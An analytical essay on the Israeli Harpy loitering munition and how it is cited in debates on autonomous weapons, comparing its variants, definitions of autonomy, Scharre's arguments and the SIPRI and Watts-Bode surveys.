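# The Israeli Harpy as an Example in Writing on Autonomous Weapons

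## What the Harpy is and what counts as an autonomous weapon

The Harpy is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead. It flies to an area, circles in search of enemy radars, and dives into one when it finds a match. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms maker, developed it in the 1980s. Weapons that circle and wait like this are now called loitering munitions. The Harpy is also an anti-radiation weapon because it homes in on radar emissions.

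Outside military circles the Harpy is known mostly as an example of an autonomous weapon. Governments have discussed such weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013, and writers on those talks still often cite the Harpy because it seems to prove that weapons which choose their own targets are already in service. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, lists "Harpy-class loitering munitions" with the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile among fielded weapons that can engage targets without a person firing each shot. Whether the Harpy is a good example depends on what it does in flight and on what "autonomous weapon" means, and both are less settled than the frequent citations suggest.

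In June 1982 the Israeli air force destroyed most of Syria's anti-aircraft missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, partly by sending in drones that provoked crews into switching on their radars. A radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and transmitting gives away its position. But a crew that expects an attack can keep its radar silent, move it, and switch it on only when aircraft come near. IAI already had missiles that needed no guidance after launch, an IAI official told Vayu Aerospace in *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, but operators were often unsure where their targets were. IAI developed the Harpy to solve this problem. The Harpy is used for the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which does not always require hitting anything, because a crew that keeps its radar off to avoid its destruction by a Harpy cannot use it to detect other aircraft.

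### One mission

Before an attack, people in the control centre of a Harpy battery plan the flight, set the waypoints and the area to patrol, and program each munition. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes a battery of three trucks with 18 canisters each, enough to put 54 munitions in the air for one coordinated attack. Shortly before launch, a radar simulator tests each seeker.

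A rocket booster then pushes the Harpy out of its canister, and a piston engine with a rear propeller takes over. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article prepared with IAI's help, describes the rest of the flight. The munition flies itself to the loitering area and orbits while its seeker scans for radar transmissions. When the seeker picks one up, the software compares the signal with a database of known air defence radars. If the signal matches, the Harpy dives steeply through the blind spot that most air defence systems have directly above them and explodes just over the antenna.

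If the radar shuts down before impact, the Harpy breaks off and returns to circling. If it finds no radar, it destroys itself over an area the crew chose in advance.

The crew decides whether to launch the Harpy, where it may search, which types of radar it may attack, and what happens if the search fails. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), likewise write that people set the loitering time, area and target category of loitering weapons beforehand. The Harpy's software determines in flight which individual radar it hits, and when and where within the area it does so. The crew need not know that a radar is there.

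None of this requires machine learning. Radars differ in the frequency they transmit on and in the length and spacing of their pulses, and a receiver can measure these features and compare them with a list. IAI does not publish which features the Harpy uses; Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, mention only "prespecified radio frequencies". Whichever it uses, this kind of matching was feasible with the electronics of the 1980s. Boulanin and Verbruggen still called machine learning in weapon systems experimental in 2017, when the Harpy had been in service for some 25 years. But such a simple check identifies only a type of transmitter and gives no information about who or what is next to it.

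### Four weapons with similar names

IAI sells a family of these munitions, and a good deal of confusion in the literature comes from running its members together.

The original Harpy is a delta-winged aircraft of about 135 kg that entered service in the early 1990s. The Harpy NG ("New Generation") appeared at the Singapore Airshow in February 2016. It combines a new radar seeker, sensitive to lower frequencies, with the airframe of the related IAI Harop. This airframe lets the NG fly farther, higher and longer than the original. The NG attacks in the same way as the original.

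Unlike the Harpy, the Harop has an operator who picks the target on a video feed and starts the attack. It carries a daylight and infrared camera in place of the Harpy's radar seeker, and a data link connects it to the operator. IAI's current brochure, *HAROP* (2025), describes "remote human-in-the-loop mission control" and an option to abort. The surveys disagree on whether the Harop can also attack without a person. Some authors call it the Harpy 2, which makes the two weapons easy to confuse.

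The Mini Harpy, which IAI unveiled in 2019, weighs 50 kg and has both a radar seeker and a camera. When the radar seeker detects a source, it can point the camera there so that an operator can look before approving a strike. IAI also lists fully autonomous operation as an option.

Published figures for how long a Harpy can fly differ, mostly because of the naming. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the best-known book on autonomous weapons, gives 2.5 hours. Watts and Bode give nine, which they took from IAI's website. The larger figure belongs to the NG. When IAI unveiled that version, Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* reported about nine hours in the air, 40 percent more than the previous model. IAI has since played down the "NG". Its October 2025 brochure is titled simply "HARPY", although the file is named Harpy NG. A reader who combines IAI's current endurance figure with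 the history in an older book will wrongly conclude that a Harpy with nine hours' endurance has been flying since the early 1990s. Watts and Bode's entry seems to mix the versions in a similar way, since it lists nine hours with a weight of 114 kg, while Ynetnews put the NG at 160 kg.

However, if nine hours is a 40 percent increase, the previous model flew for about 6.4 hours, not 2.5. Ynetnews may have been comparing the NG with the Harop, which has the same airframe and, according to Flight International's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, could fly for six hours. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016), covering the same air show, gave the NG only about six hours. The 2.5-hour figure probably describes an early Harpy, and none of these numbers should be treated as precise.

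| | Original Harpy | Harpy NG | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | Radar signals | Radar signals, wider band | Camera | Radar signals and camera |
| Who picks the individual target | The munition | The munition | An operator | An operator, or the munition as an option |
| Endurance | 2.5 hours (*Army of None*) | 9 hours (Ynetnews) or about 6 (Defense Update) | 9 hours (IAI); earlier 6 (Flight International) | At least 80 minutes (IAI) |

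### Buyers and combat record

IAI does not name the Harpy's customers and states on its website only that the weapon is "Operational with several Air Forces". Every list of buyers therefore rests on press reports and other people's lists. Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey appear on nearly all of them, but Chile appears on only some. Scharre includes it, as did Defense Update in 2016, but Defense Update's older account of the Harpy left it out, as do Watts and Bode and the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Chile may have bought some, or an early mistake may have spread from list to list. No contract or official statement has surfaced, so Chile is best marked as unconfirmed.

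The Chinese purchase is the best documented because it caused a diplomatic dispute. According to DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, Israel sold Harpys to China in 1995, and observers spotted them in a Chinese exercise in 2002. When the Harpys came back to Israel for an upgrade in 2004, the United States demanded that Israel keep them. Israel eventually returned them without the upgrade.

There is solid evidence that the Harop has been used in combat, but little that the Harpy has. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2016 and again in the 2020 war, when they destroyed air defence systems. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman blamed a Harop for a 2016 strike on a bus that killed seven volunteers. Watts and Bode record all of this under the Harop and list no combat use in their Harpy entry.

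IAI's *HARPY* (2025) lists "Remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" as the Harpy's first highlight, but gives no date, place or user. The Harop brochure has the same line, so it looks more like standard marketing copy than a report of events. IAI's website calls the Harop "combat proven" but does not use that phrase for the Harpy. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, an article sponsored by IAI, credits the Harop with hundreds of combat launches and a 98 percent success rate (a seller's figure), but makes no similar claim for the Harpy.

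The most likely case of a real Harpy strike is from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On 8 May the Indian government announced that its forces had attacked air defence radars at several places in Pakistan and knocked out an air defence system at Lahore, but it did not name the weapon. Pakistan's military identified the Indian drones it had shot down as Harops, while some Indian news outlets credited the Harpy. India owns both. The Harpy reports are plausible because the weapon is designed to attack radars, but a Harop can hit the same radar with an operator choosing the target. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop*, published in June 2026, mentions recent battlefield use of IAI's systems by Azerbaijan and India but does not distinguish between the munitions, so it does not settle the question.

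There is therefore good public evidence for what IAI built and sold, but not for the claim that Harpys have picked out and destroyed radars in war. Writers who make that claim have quite possibly mistaken a Harop for a Harpy.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually sort them by what a person can still do once the machine is running. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out the three standard terms. With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits for a person before it goes on. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine acts by itself and nobody can step in.

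The Harop, as IAI describes it, has a person in the loop. Many ship and base defence systems have an automatic mode with a person on the loop, because incoming missiles leave no time to approve each shot. The Harpy falls into the last group, with the person out of the loop. It has an abort function, but this is triggered when the radar goes silent, so on IAI's public account the only person who can call off a Harpy's dive is the enemy operator who switches off the radar. Watts and Bode note that IAI has at some point worked on a data link that would let an operator designate targets for the Harpy remotely. A Harpy with a working link could belong in a different group, but it is not public which customers, if any, have one.

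Scharre and Horowitz also insist on separating how much a machine does without people from how sophisticated it is, a distinction that a lot of writing about the Harpy misses. A mine has a human out of the loop, though it runs on a simple switch. Similarly, the Harpy can be fully autonomous in their sense while being a very simple device by the standards of current AI.

### Three official definitions

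There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, and the Harpy's status changes with the one an author picks.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. On an ordinary reading, the Harpy is autonomous. Calling it semi-autonomous would mean treating every radar of certain types inside a certain area as a specific group that the crew has selected. That is a stretch, because the crew may not know whether the area contains any such radars, and IAI's main selling point is that the Harpy needs no prior intelligence on the target's location.

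The objection is stronger for some missions than for others. Ynetnews reported that operators can program the NG with a primary target, a secondary one, and a place to crash if it finds neither. A crew that sends an NG against one radar it has already located is using it much like an ordinary guided missile. But under the directive, the category depends on what a system can do, so using the NG this way does not take it out of the category.

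The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Its 2021 position explains that after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers a strike when it matches a generalised "target profile", so the user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. This could also describe the Harpy, with its library of radar signals as the profile. However, the Red Cross also regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's directive excludes them. Someone who adopts the Red Cross definition can therefore call the Harpy autonomous but cannot present it as a rare or early case, since armies have laid mines for well over a century.

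Britain used a narrower definition. In doctrine that the Ministry of Defence used in the 2010s and has since withdrawn, fully autonomous weapons were machines "with the ability to understand higher-level intent", which could decide on a course of action without relying on human oversight. The Harpy does not meet this definition, because its software holds a list of signals and a search area but no representation of what the commander wants to achieve. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire an hour after launch, a Harpy without a data link would still dive on the next matching radar.

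Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, endorses two criticisms of the British wording: it set a technical threshold so high that perhaps no machine could meet it, and it cut Britain off from the definitions other states were using. Both seem right, though there was a reasonable argument for a high threshold. Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that a definition that covers many existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because the worry about autonomous weapons is mostly about future ones. They allowed for "rare exceptions", which could include the Harpy. The British wording excluded every weapon in service anywhere, so a government could oppose fully autonomous weapons without giving up any system it owned.

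The choice of definition may soon have practical consequences for the Harpy in the United States. In June 2026 the American company Palladyne AI agreed with IAI to manufacture, integrate and market the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The Jerusalem Post reported that Palladyne will adapt the munitions to American requirements and make components in the United States, while IAI supplies engineering support and key subsystems. Palladyne's product page, *HARPY*, advertises the weapon as "Fully autonomous". Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts semi-autonomous ones. If the Pentagon wants the Harpy as advertised, it will probably have to put the weapon through that review.

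## Paul Scharre's Army of None

Paul Scharre probably did the most to make the Harpy a standard example. A former US Army sniper, he worked as a civilian policy analyst in the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09. Since 2014 he has studied autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

Scharre has used the Harpy to make different points over the years. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), an essay for the website Just Security, he was puzzled that it was the only weapon of its kind he knew of in use. The technology was decades old, and many people assumed that armies would readily adopt simple autonomous weapons for uncluttered places. In the 2015 working paper, Scharre and Horowitz used a definition meant to exclude most existing weapons. The Harpy was an exception, one of two fully autonomous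 weapons they found in service. The other was the PMK-2, a Russian sea mine that releases a homing torpedo.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre treats the Harpy as a warning, where it had earlier been treated as an exception. He writes in the introduction that people can still step in when automatic systems defend ships and bases, but that weapons like the Harpy have "already crossed the line to full autonomy". He contrasts the Harpy with the Predator, a drone that a person flies by remote control, and adds that the Harpy may be only the beginning.

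The Predator is an odd comparison because it is an aircraft that returns from its missions. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz themselves objected to grouping the Harpy with such drones, since it is "essentially a wide-area loitering cruise missile". Scharre makes his actual argument in the book's third chapter, where he compares the Harpy with another missile instead.

### Freedom, not intelligence

Scharre considers the whole weapon system rather than just the munition. The system has to search for targets, decide whether to attack, and carry out the attack. When a fighter pilot fires an air-to-air missile, the aircraft's radar searches for the target, the pilot decides, and the missile attacks. Scharre calls a system semi-autonomous if a person makes the decision, however much of the rest is automated, and autonomous if machines do all three tasks.

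Homing munitions steer themselves, and often nobody can call them back. Scharre does not count them as autonomous, though, because a person chooses the target before launch. He compares them to a police dog sent after a particular suspect, rather than a stray that roams the streets and chooses whom to attack.

The limits of a homing munition keep the choice of target with a person. The munition has little time to search, and its seeker covers a small area. Firing one without a known target would almost certainly waste it, so the crew first has to learn about the target from a radar, a sonar or a satellite. A Harpy can search for hours, so its crew doesn't need this information. Scharre writes that the crew has decided to destroy any enemy radar in a certain area and period, but "the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it destroys".

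Scharre and Horowitz concede that a loitering munition may have sensors and algorithms no better than a homing munition's. In *Army of None*, Scharre writes that "it is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon." By freedom he means how long and how widely a weapon can search.

He applies the same test to some awkward cases. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon scatters 40 small warheads over several acres, each of which searches for a vehicle to hit. A warhead can search for only a few seconds, so the pilot must already know that a group of tanks is there. Scharre therefore places the weapon close to homing munitions. An ordinary mine can wait for years but cannot go in search of a target. A mine that releases a torpedo can pursue a ship some distance away, which in his view makes it more like a loitering munition.

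### Four and a half minutes against two and a half hours

Scharre's main comparison is with the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), an American missile that aircraft fire at the same kind of target. He gives it a range of 90 km and a top speed of 1,200 km/h. At that speed, it would cover its full range in four and a half minutes. The Harpy's 2.5 hours of flight are about 33 times as long, and the nine hours that IAI now advertises are 120 times as long.

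These numbers are rough. A missile does not hold its top speed all the way, so the real HARM flies for somewhat longer. *Raytheon (Texas Instruments) AGM-88 HARM* (Parsch, 2002) lists different specifications, a range of up to 150 km and a speed above Mach 2, which give a flight time of roughly four minutes. Even the combination least favourable to Scharre, 150 km at 1,200 km/h, gives only seven and a half minutes, and a Harpy with 2.5 hours' endurance flies 20 times as long.

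The difference in range is much smaller. Scharre puts the Harpy's range at 500 km, less than six times the HARM's. The Harpy's main advantage is that it can wait. If the radar is off when a HARM comes within range, the missile has nothing to lock on to and destroys itself. A Harpy can still be overhead an hour later when the crew switches the radar back on.

But 33 times as long is still a difference of degree. Both weapons detect a radar signal and steer into its source. Scharre's distinction depends on the extra time creating a difference in kind, between a weapon that attacks a target a person chose and one that selects its own.

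### Gubrud's objection

The physicist Mark Gubrud, who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, rejects that line. In November 2014 Horowitz and Scharre asked in an article on the CNAS website, *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), whether homing munitions, in use since the Second World War, are "killer robots" too. Gubrud replied in December with a blog post, "Killer Robots and Laser-Guided Bombs". The exchange continued in the working paper of February 2015, and that April Gubrud (2015) set out his case at length in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

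He argues that the distinction depends on a person "selecting" the target, and that nobody has explained what selecting involves. A person might specify a target by name, type, location or behaviour. If nominating a target is enough, he writes, even the Terminator could count as semi-autonomous, as long as a human gave it its orders.

Gubrud also thinks that the missile makes a decision, whatever the person intended. For example, the computer on an anti-ship missile approaching an unknown ship compares the sensor readings with a database, scores how well they match, and attacks if the score passes a threshold. The threshold must be below certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. The person may have meant to hit an enemy cruiser, but the missile can use only the readings, which might come from a cruise liner.

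Gubrud therefore proposed calling a system autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention. If it hits what its user intended, he wrote, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." Many homing missiles would then be autonomous, including any that lock on to a target only after launch. Scharre and Horowitz replied that, by this definition, autonomous weapons have existed for some seventy years and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the fuss is about the future, and that a treaty could list older weapons as exceptions.

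The HARM is a good test of this dispute, because crews can fire it in three ways, which Parsch describes:

- In target-of-opportunity mode, the missile's seeker has already detected a radar, and the crew decides whether to fire at it.
- In self-protect mode, the aircraft's warning receiver detects radars, and a launch computer works out which one to attack and passes the data to the missile.
- In pre-briefed mode, the crew fires from long range towards a known threat, and the missile locks on in flight if it detects the radar.

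Scharre's account fits the HARM's target-of-opportunity mode well but the other modes less well. In self-protect mode, a computer chooses the target, and the pilot may do little more than consent. Pre-briefed mode somewhat resembles a very short Harpy mission, since the seeker need not have detected anything at launch. It is probably the same as the "preemptive" mode listed in a photo caption, Misawa Air Base's *HARM* (2017). *HARM Missile*, a US Navy training text, describes pre-briefed mode as sending the missile to the vicinity of "known or expected targets". So it is not quite true that a HARM crew must always have a specific, confirmed radar to shoot at.

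The best reply on Scharre's side is that the important difference between the weapons is what a crew must believe for a launch to make sense. A crew that fires a pre-briefed HARM believes that a radar in a particular place will be transmitting within the next few minutes, and if the crew is wrong, the missile is wasted. A Harpy crew doesn't need to believe anything about a particular radar. It also gives up control for much longer, so friendly forces may have moved into the area by the time the munition finds a target. On this view, the Harpy's extra hours in the air matter because they let people use it in a way that would be pointless with a HARM.

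This reply works for the Harpy and for most uses of the HARM, but it makes the category depend partly on how people use a weapon. Scharre and Horowitz accept this. They tell readers to consider doctrine as well as technical specifications, and they define an autonomous weapon by what it "is intended to" do, whereas the Pentagon's directive defines one by what it "can" do. Neither they nor Scharre in his book say how many minutes of searching would make a homing munition an autonomous weapon, so a missile that could search for half an hour would be hard to classify.

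Gubrud is right that the step inside the machine is much the same in the Harpy and the HARM. But he needs a distinction close to Scharre's himself, because one of his proposed treaty rules would bar autonomous systems from seeking "generic target classes", and "enemy radars" is such a class. The Harpy would run into problems under either man's scheme. They disagree about whether weapons like the HARM, and their more capable successors, should escape scrutiny because a person named the target first. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview from March 2026, Horowitz was again explaining how hard it is to discuss autonomous weapons without including existing guided ones.

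### Why there are so few

Scharre found only one weapon of this kind in service, the Harpy, plus reports that China had copied it. If such weapons are useful and easy to build, one would expect many armies to have developed their own. To explain why they haven't, he looks at an earlier American weapon.

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) was in service with the US Navy from 1982 to 1994. A ship or submarine would launch it over the horizon towards a place where Soviet ships might be. The missile would then fly a search pattern, look for a ship's radar signature, and attack what it found. Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon, though nobody saw it that way at the time. The Navy never fired it in combat.

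Scharre asked Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who had trained on the TASM in the 1980s, why the Navy gave it up. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He said the missile could fly beyond the range of the ship's own sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first, and the target kept moving while the missile was on its way. A wider search pattern made the missile more likely to find the enemy ship, but also more likely to come across a merchant ship, and it could not reliably tell the two apart. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but they were otherwise unlikely to get approval to fire.

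McGrath also worried about wasting missiles. Modern ones can cost more than a million dollars each, and a ship carries only so many and may have to fight again the next day. He would have wanted to know that a target was there before he launched, which removes much of the point of a missile that can find its own target. He chose a data link when asked what he would most like in a future weapon.

This is one officer's account of one missile, and Scharre offers it only as a possible explanation, but it fits the Harpy's continued use quite well. A simple seeker may mistake a merchant ship for a warship, but an air defence radar can be identified by its signal. Scharre notes that tanks are harder targets than radars because they do not transmit. Waste is also less of a worry, because a Harpy that finds no target may still have kept the enemy's radars switched off. The Harpy may therefore be rare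 because few targets other than radars suit such a weapon.

Scharre does not expect this to hold armies back forever. A drone that can return with its weapons unused removes the problem of waste. Enemies can also jam data links, and a military that loses contact with its drones will have to decide what they may do on their own. He thinks reusable drones, much more than better loitering munitions, could make autonomous attack attractive.

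### Radars and people

The Harpy is also a limited example because it targets radars, not people. Scharre and Horowitz argue that weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at objects pose meaningfully different levels of risk, because soldiers are hard to tell from civilians. In the book's introduction, Scharre describes a girl of five or six who scouted his sniper team's position for the Taliban in Afghanistan. He believes that the laws of war allowed his team to shoot her, but that doing so would plainly have been wrong. Attacking a radar does not require that kind of judgement about the target.

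The Harpy's seeker homes in on radars rather than people, but its attack can still harm a radar's crew and anyone else nearby.

### How the claim changes in retelling

Other writers have often used Scharre's example without his qualifications. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton repeats the HARM comparison accurately but writes that Scharre defines loitering munitions as a type of fully autonomous weapon in which no human can intervene. Scharre does introduce them as an example of such weapons, but a few sentences later he explains that some are semi-autonomous because they have a radio link through which a person approves each target.

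The mistake is understandable, because Atherton's version is close to what Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015. They described loitering munitions as weapons that select their own targets, and concluded that the Harpy was the only one in operation. By 2018 Scharre treated how a weapon flies and who picks its target as separate questions.

It is still a serious mistake. Atherton goes on to discuss the Harop and the American Switchblade, whose operator guides the attack by video, and to list the many countries that make or buy loitering munitions. A reader who applies the definition to that list will conclude that fully autonomous weapons are common, when Scharre's point was that they are rare.

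ARI lists the Harpy with the Phalanx, the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defence system, but Scharre separates it from these defensive systems. Their crews are on the spot and can intervene or, if the software stops responding, physically disable them. The crew of a Harpy can do neither after launch.

It is not clear whether Scharre still uses the example, but his interest in time and space has lasted. Scharre (2023) pointed out that the old Directive 3000.09 required only a limit on time, while the revised version added geography, so the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". A Harpy would probably meet that requirement, because it searches a set area and destroys itself if the search fails.

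His more recent public comments deal with newer technology. CNAS's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a March interview, is about the AI company Anthropic's objection to the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. According to a machine-written summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), Scharre warned in the interview about people who are nominally in the loop but approve an AI system's suggested targets without really examining them.

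## The surveys by SIPRI and by Watts and Bode

Scharre found one weapon of this kind in service, while Boulanin and Verbruggen's SIPRI survey, published the year before his book, found four. The difference is smaller than it looks, because SIPRI did not count the same things as Scharre.

SIPRI did its study to help diplomats. After three years of informal talks, the CCW states had just set up a formal group of experts on autonomous weapons. Nineteen states wanted a ban, and most of the others said they were still trying to understand the subject. The German, Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the study, which spent one year examining what weapons could already do.

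Boulanin and Verbruggen took functions such as navigation and targeting one at a time and asked how much of each a machine could do without a person, rather than trying to settle which weapons count as "autonomous". By April 2017 their dataset held 381 military systems, 175 of them armed, from twelve countries with large arms industries. At least 154 systems had some autonomy in targeting, but that includes systems that only track or rank targets for a person.

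All of this came from interviews and open sources, including company websites, press releases, newspapers and YouTube videos. The authors tried to find three independent sources for each system but found many systems hard to verify. They marked entries in their tables where the information conflicted or sources were scarce.

They left out guided munitions, which would have needed a study of their own. They also left out loitering weapons that cannot stay in the air for more than about 30 minutes, such as the American Switchblade, which can fly for ten minutes.

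### Four weapons or one

Most of the loitering weapons that SIPRI found work by remote control. Only four operational ones could find, track and attack targets by themselves after launch, and all four are Israeli. Three are IAI's Harpy, Harpy NG and Harop. The fourth is the Orbiter 1K, from a company called Aeronautics. SIPRI recorded them as follows:

| | Loitering time | Number of users | Can a person be in the loop? |
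|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 2 hours | 6 | No |
| Harpy NG | 9 hours | 1 | Yes |
| Harop | 6 hours | 5 | Yes |
| Orbiter 1K | 3 hours | 1 | Yes |

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the autonomous mode seemed to be only for attacking air defences. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, an operator would watch through the weapon's camera and could call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

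SIPRI therefore counted every weapon with an autonomous mode, even if it could also work with a person in the loop. Excluding weapons that can do both leaves only the original Harpy, which is Scharre's answer. SIPRI's count is closer to the Pentagon's directive, which classifies weapons by what they can do.

The two counts are not fully independent, because SIPRI cites a 2015 book chapter by Scharre in a footnote to its count. SIPRI must have had another source too, since IAI did not unveil the Harpy NG until February 2016. Still, the agreement about the original Harpy is weaker confirmation than if two researchers had worked separately.

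SIPRI's entry for the Harpy NG is also doubtful. It describes a human-in-the-loop mode in which the operator uses optical and infrared sensors, but the NG has only a radar seeker. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, mention no such mode for the NG. Boulanin and Verbruggen may have applied a description of the Harop to both weapons. If so, two of the four had no human-in-the-loop mode, but they are versions of the same munition, so Scharre's count of one is still correct.

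In another way, four is too low, because it leaves out the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile that a crew can send to an area to look for armoured vehicles. The missile compares radar images with its target type and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Once launched, it needs no further human input, though the crew can choose to guide it with a laser. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that it works much like a loitering weapon in this respect, and they list it as operational. They left it out only because they had excluded guided munitions. Yet a few pages later they call loitering weapons the only "offensive" type known to find and attack targets autonomously. Four is the number of loitering weapons with an autonomous mode that SIPRI found in 2017, not the number of weapons in the world that could pick their own targets.

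### The programmes that Israel's competitors dropped

Germany, Britain and the United States started work on loitering weapons that would attack by themselves. The United States cancelled Tacit Rainbow in 1991, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) in 2007 and the Non-Line-of-Sight Launch System in 2011. Germany ended its Taifun, also called TARES, in 2006. Britain's BLADE project, which had American and Israeli partners, also ended. None got past research and development, and Israel came to dominate the market.

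Boulanin and Verbruggen mention technical problems and cost, but they consider controversy over autonomous targeting a key reason for the cancellations. Their evidence for this is thin. They give one specific, that the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times, and they take it from a 2007 think-tank study by Barry Watts (not the Tom Watts of the catalogue). That reluctance may well explain why LOCAAS was cancelled, but a 2007 study can't show why a program was cancelled in 2011, and at this point in the survey they cite nothing similar about the German or British decisions.

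The word "controversy" may also mislead by suggesting public protest. The air force's reported worry sounds more like the reluctance McGrath describes among naval officers to fire the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile. Both accounts suggest that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid such weapons, whatever campaigners do. Boulanin and Verbruggen seem to have regarded the matter as open, since they suggested that CCW delegates find out more about the debate over LOCAAS and similar programmes.

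### "Unproblematic", and three variables

Boulanin and Verbruggen expected that a large majority of states and civil society experts would find most existing systems "unproblematic", but they did not test this prediction with a poll. It covers all the systems in their survey, including many defensive systems that work under human supervision, so it is not a verdict on the Harpy in particular. It also applies only to how armed forces were using the systems at the time.

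They wanted delegates to explain *why* these uses were acceptable and at what point they would stop being so. For this they proposed loitering weapons as a case study, since these are offensive and already in service. Delegates would vary three things:

- the nature and complexity of the area where the weapon flies
- how long it loiters
- what command people have over it while it loiters

SIPRI did not work through the exercise, but it might go as follows for the Harpy. If a crew sent one for two hours over empty desert, where the only radars belonged to an enemy air defence battery, few delegates would object. If the Harpy instead had nine hours and the area included the edge of a city, the radar it found might stand next to a block of flats, and the crew's knowledge of who was nearby might be most of a day old. A data link that let an operator stop the attack would help, but only if the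 operator could see what was around the radar. Many delegates would change their answer somewhere between these two cases, and the exercise would show which variable had changed it.

This is a better use of the Harpy than asking whether it is "fully autonomous", a question that Boulanin and Verbruggen thought the CCW talks were stuck on. But their list leaves out the type of target. A weapon that searched for people rather than radars would alarm many delegates even if it searched only a small area for ten minutes. The omission mattered little in 2017, when the autonomous modes SIPRI knew of seemed to be for attacking air defences, but it mattered more by 2023, when many of the newer loitering munitions were designed for use against people.

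### Twenty-four munitions

Watts and Bode describe 24 loitering munitions from ten countries. They set no minimum flight time, so they include the Switchblade. They summarise what public sources say about each munition's autonomy instead of giving it a score. Bode and Watts build an argument on this material in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). The University of Southern Denmark published the report in collaboration with Article 36, a British group that wants legal limits on autonomous weapons.

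Watts and Bode's catalogue lists only three of the 24 weapons as anti-radiation weapons: the Harpy, the Harop and Taiwan's Chien Hsiang. Watts and Bode count 14 that can be used against people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities. The anti-personnel group includes the Orbiter 1K, which is somewhat at odds with SIPRI's view that its autonomous mode was for attacking air defences.

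The Harpy entry's account of how the weapon selects and attacks a target comes entirely from IAI, the manufacturer, and from the Aviationist article that IAI helped to prepare. The entry's section on autonomy has 13 footnotes. Ten cite IAI's website or promotional videos, and two cite only the Aviationist article. The last cites Aviation Week and PAX, but it concerns the Mini Harpy.

Watts and Bode caution that their entries are indicative rather than definite, because public information has gaps and they have neither used these weapons nor watched anyone test them. They add that "autonomy" is a politicised word with several meanings, which makes sources vague and sometimes contradictory. They also do not know the rules under which armed forces operate the weapons, so they cannot say whether anyone has fielded a feature that a brochure advertises.

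Bode and Watts apply this last caution to the Harpy, writing that it is unclear whether systems like it have been fielded in an autonomous mode. But if SIPRI is right, the original Harpy has only an autonomous mode, so any air force that fields it fields it in that mode. Their doubt would be sensible for a weapon with two modes. It remains uncertain whether anyone has fired a Harpy in war, and whether some customers bought the data link.

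A manufacturer may overstate or understate a weapon's autonomy. IAI uses full autonomy to market the Harpy and human control to market the Harop, so it has an interest in both claims. The claim about the Harpy has at least some independent support, because the munition carries no camera and an operator would have no picture of the target to judge.

### The Harop as a test of the sources

The Harop is harder to classify. SIPRI lists it among the four weapons with an autonomous mode and doesn't mark the information as conflicting, but IAI says it has a person in the loop. Watts and Bode quote both IAI and analysts who call the Harop an anti-radiation weapon that homes in on radars without human intervention.

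These claims can be checked against the catalogue's list of sensors, which includes cameras for the Harop but no radar seeker. In SIPRI's account of the autonomous mode, the weapon arrives over its area and switches on an anti-radar seeker, which a Harop with only cameras could not do. It might instead recognise targets in its camera images, but that is a much harder task, and neither survey gives evidence that the Harop can do it.

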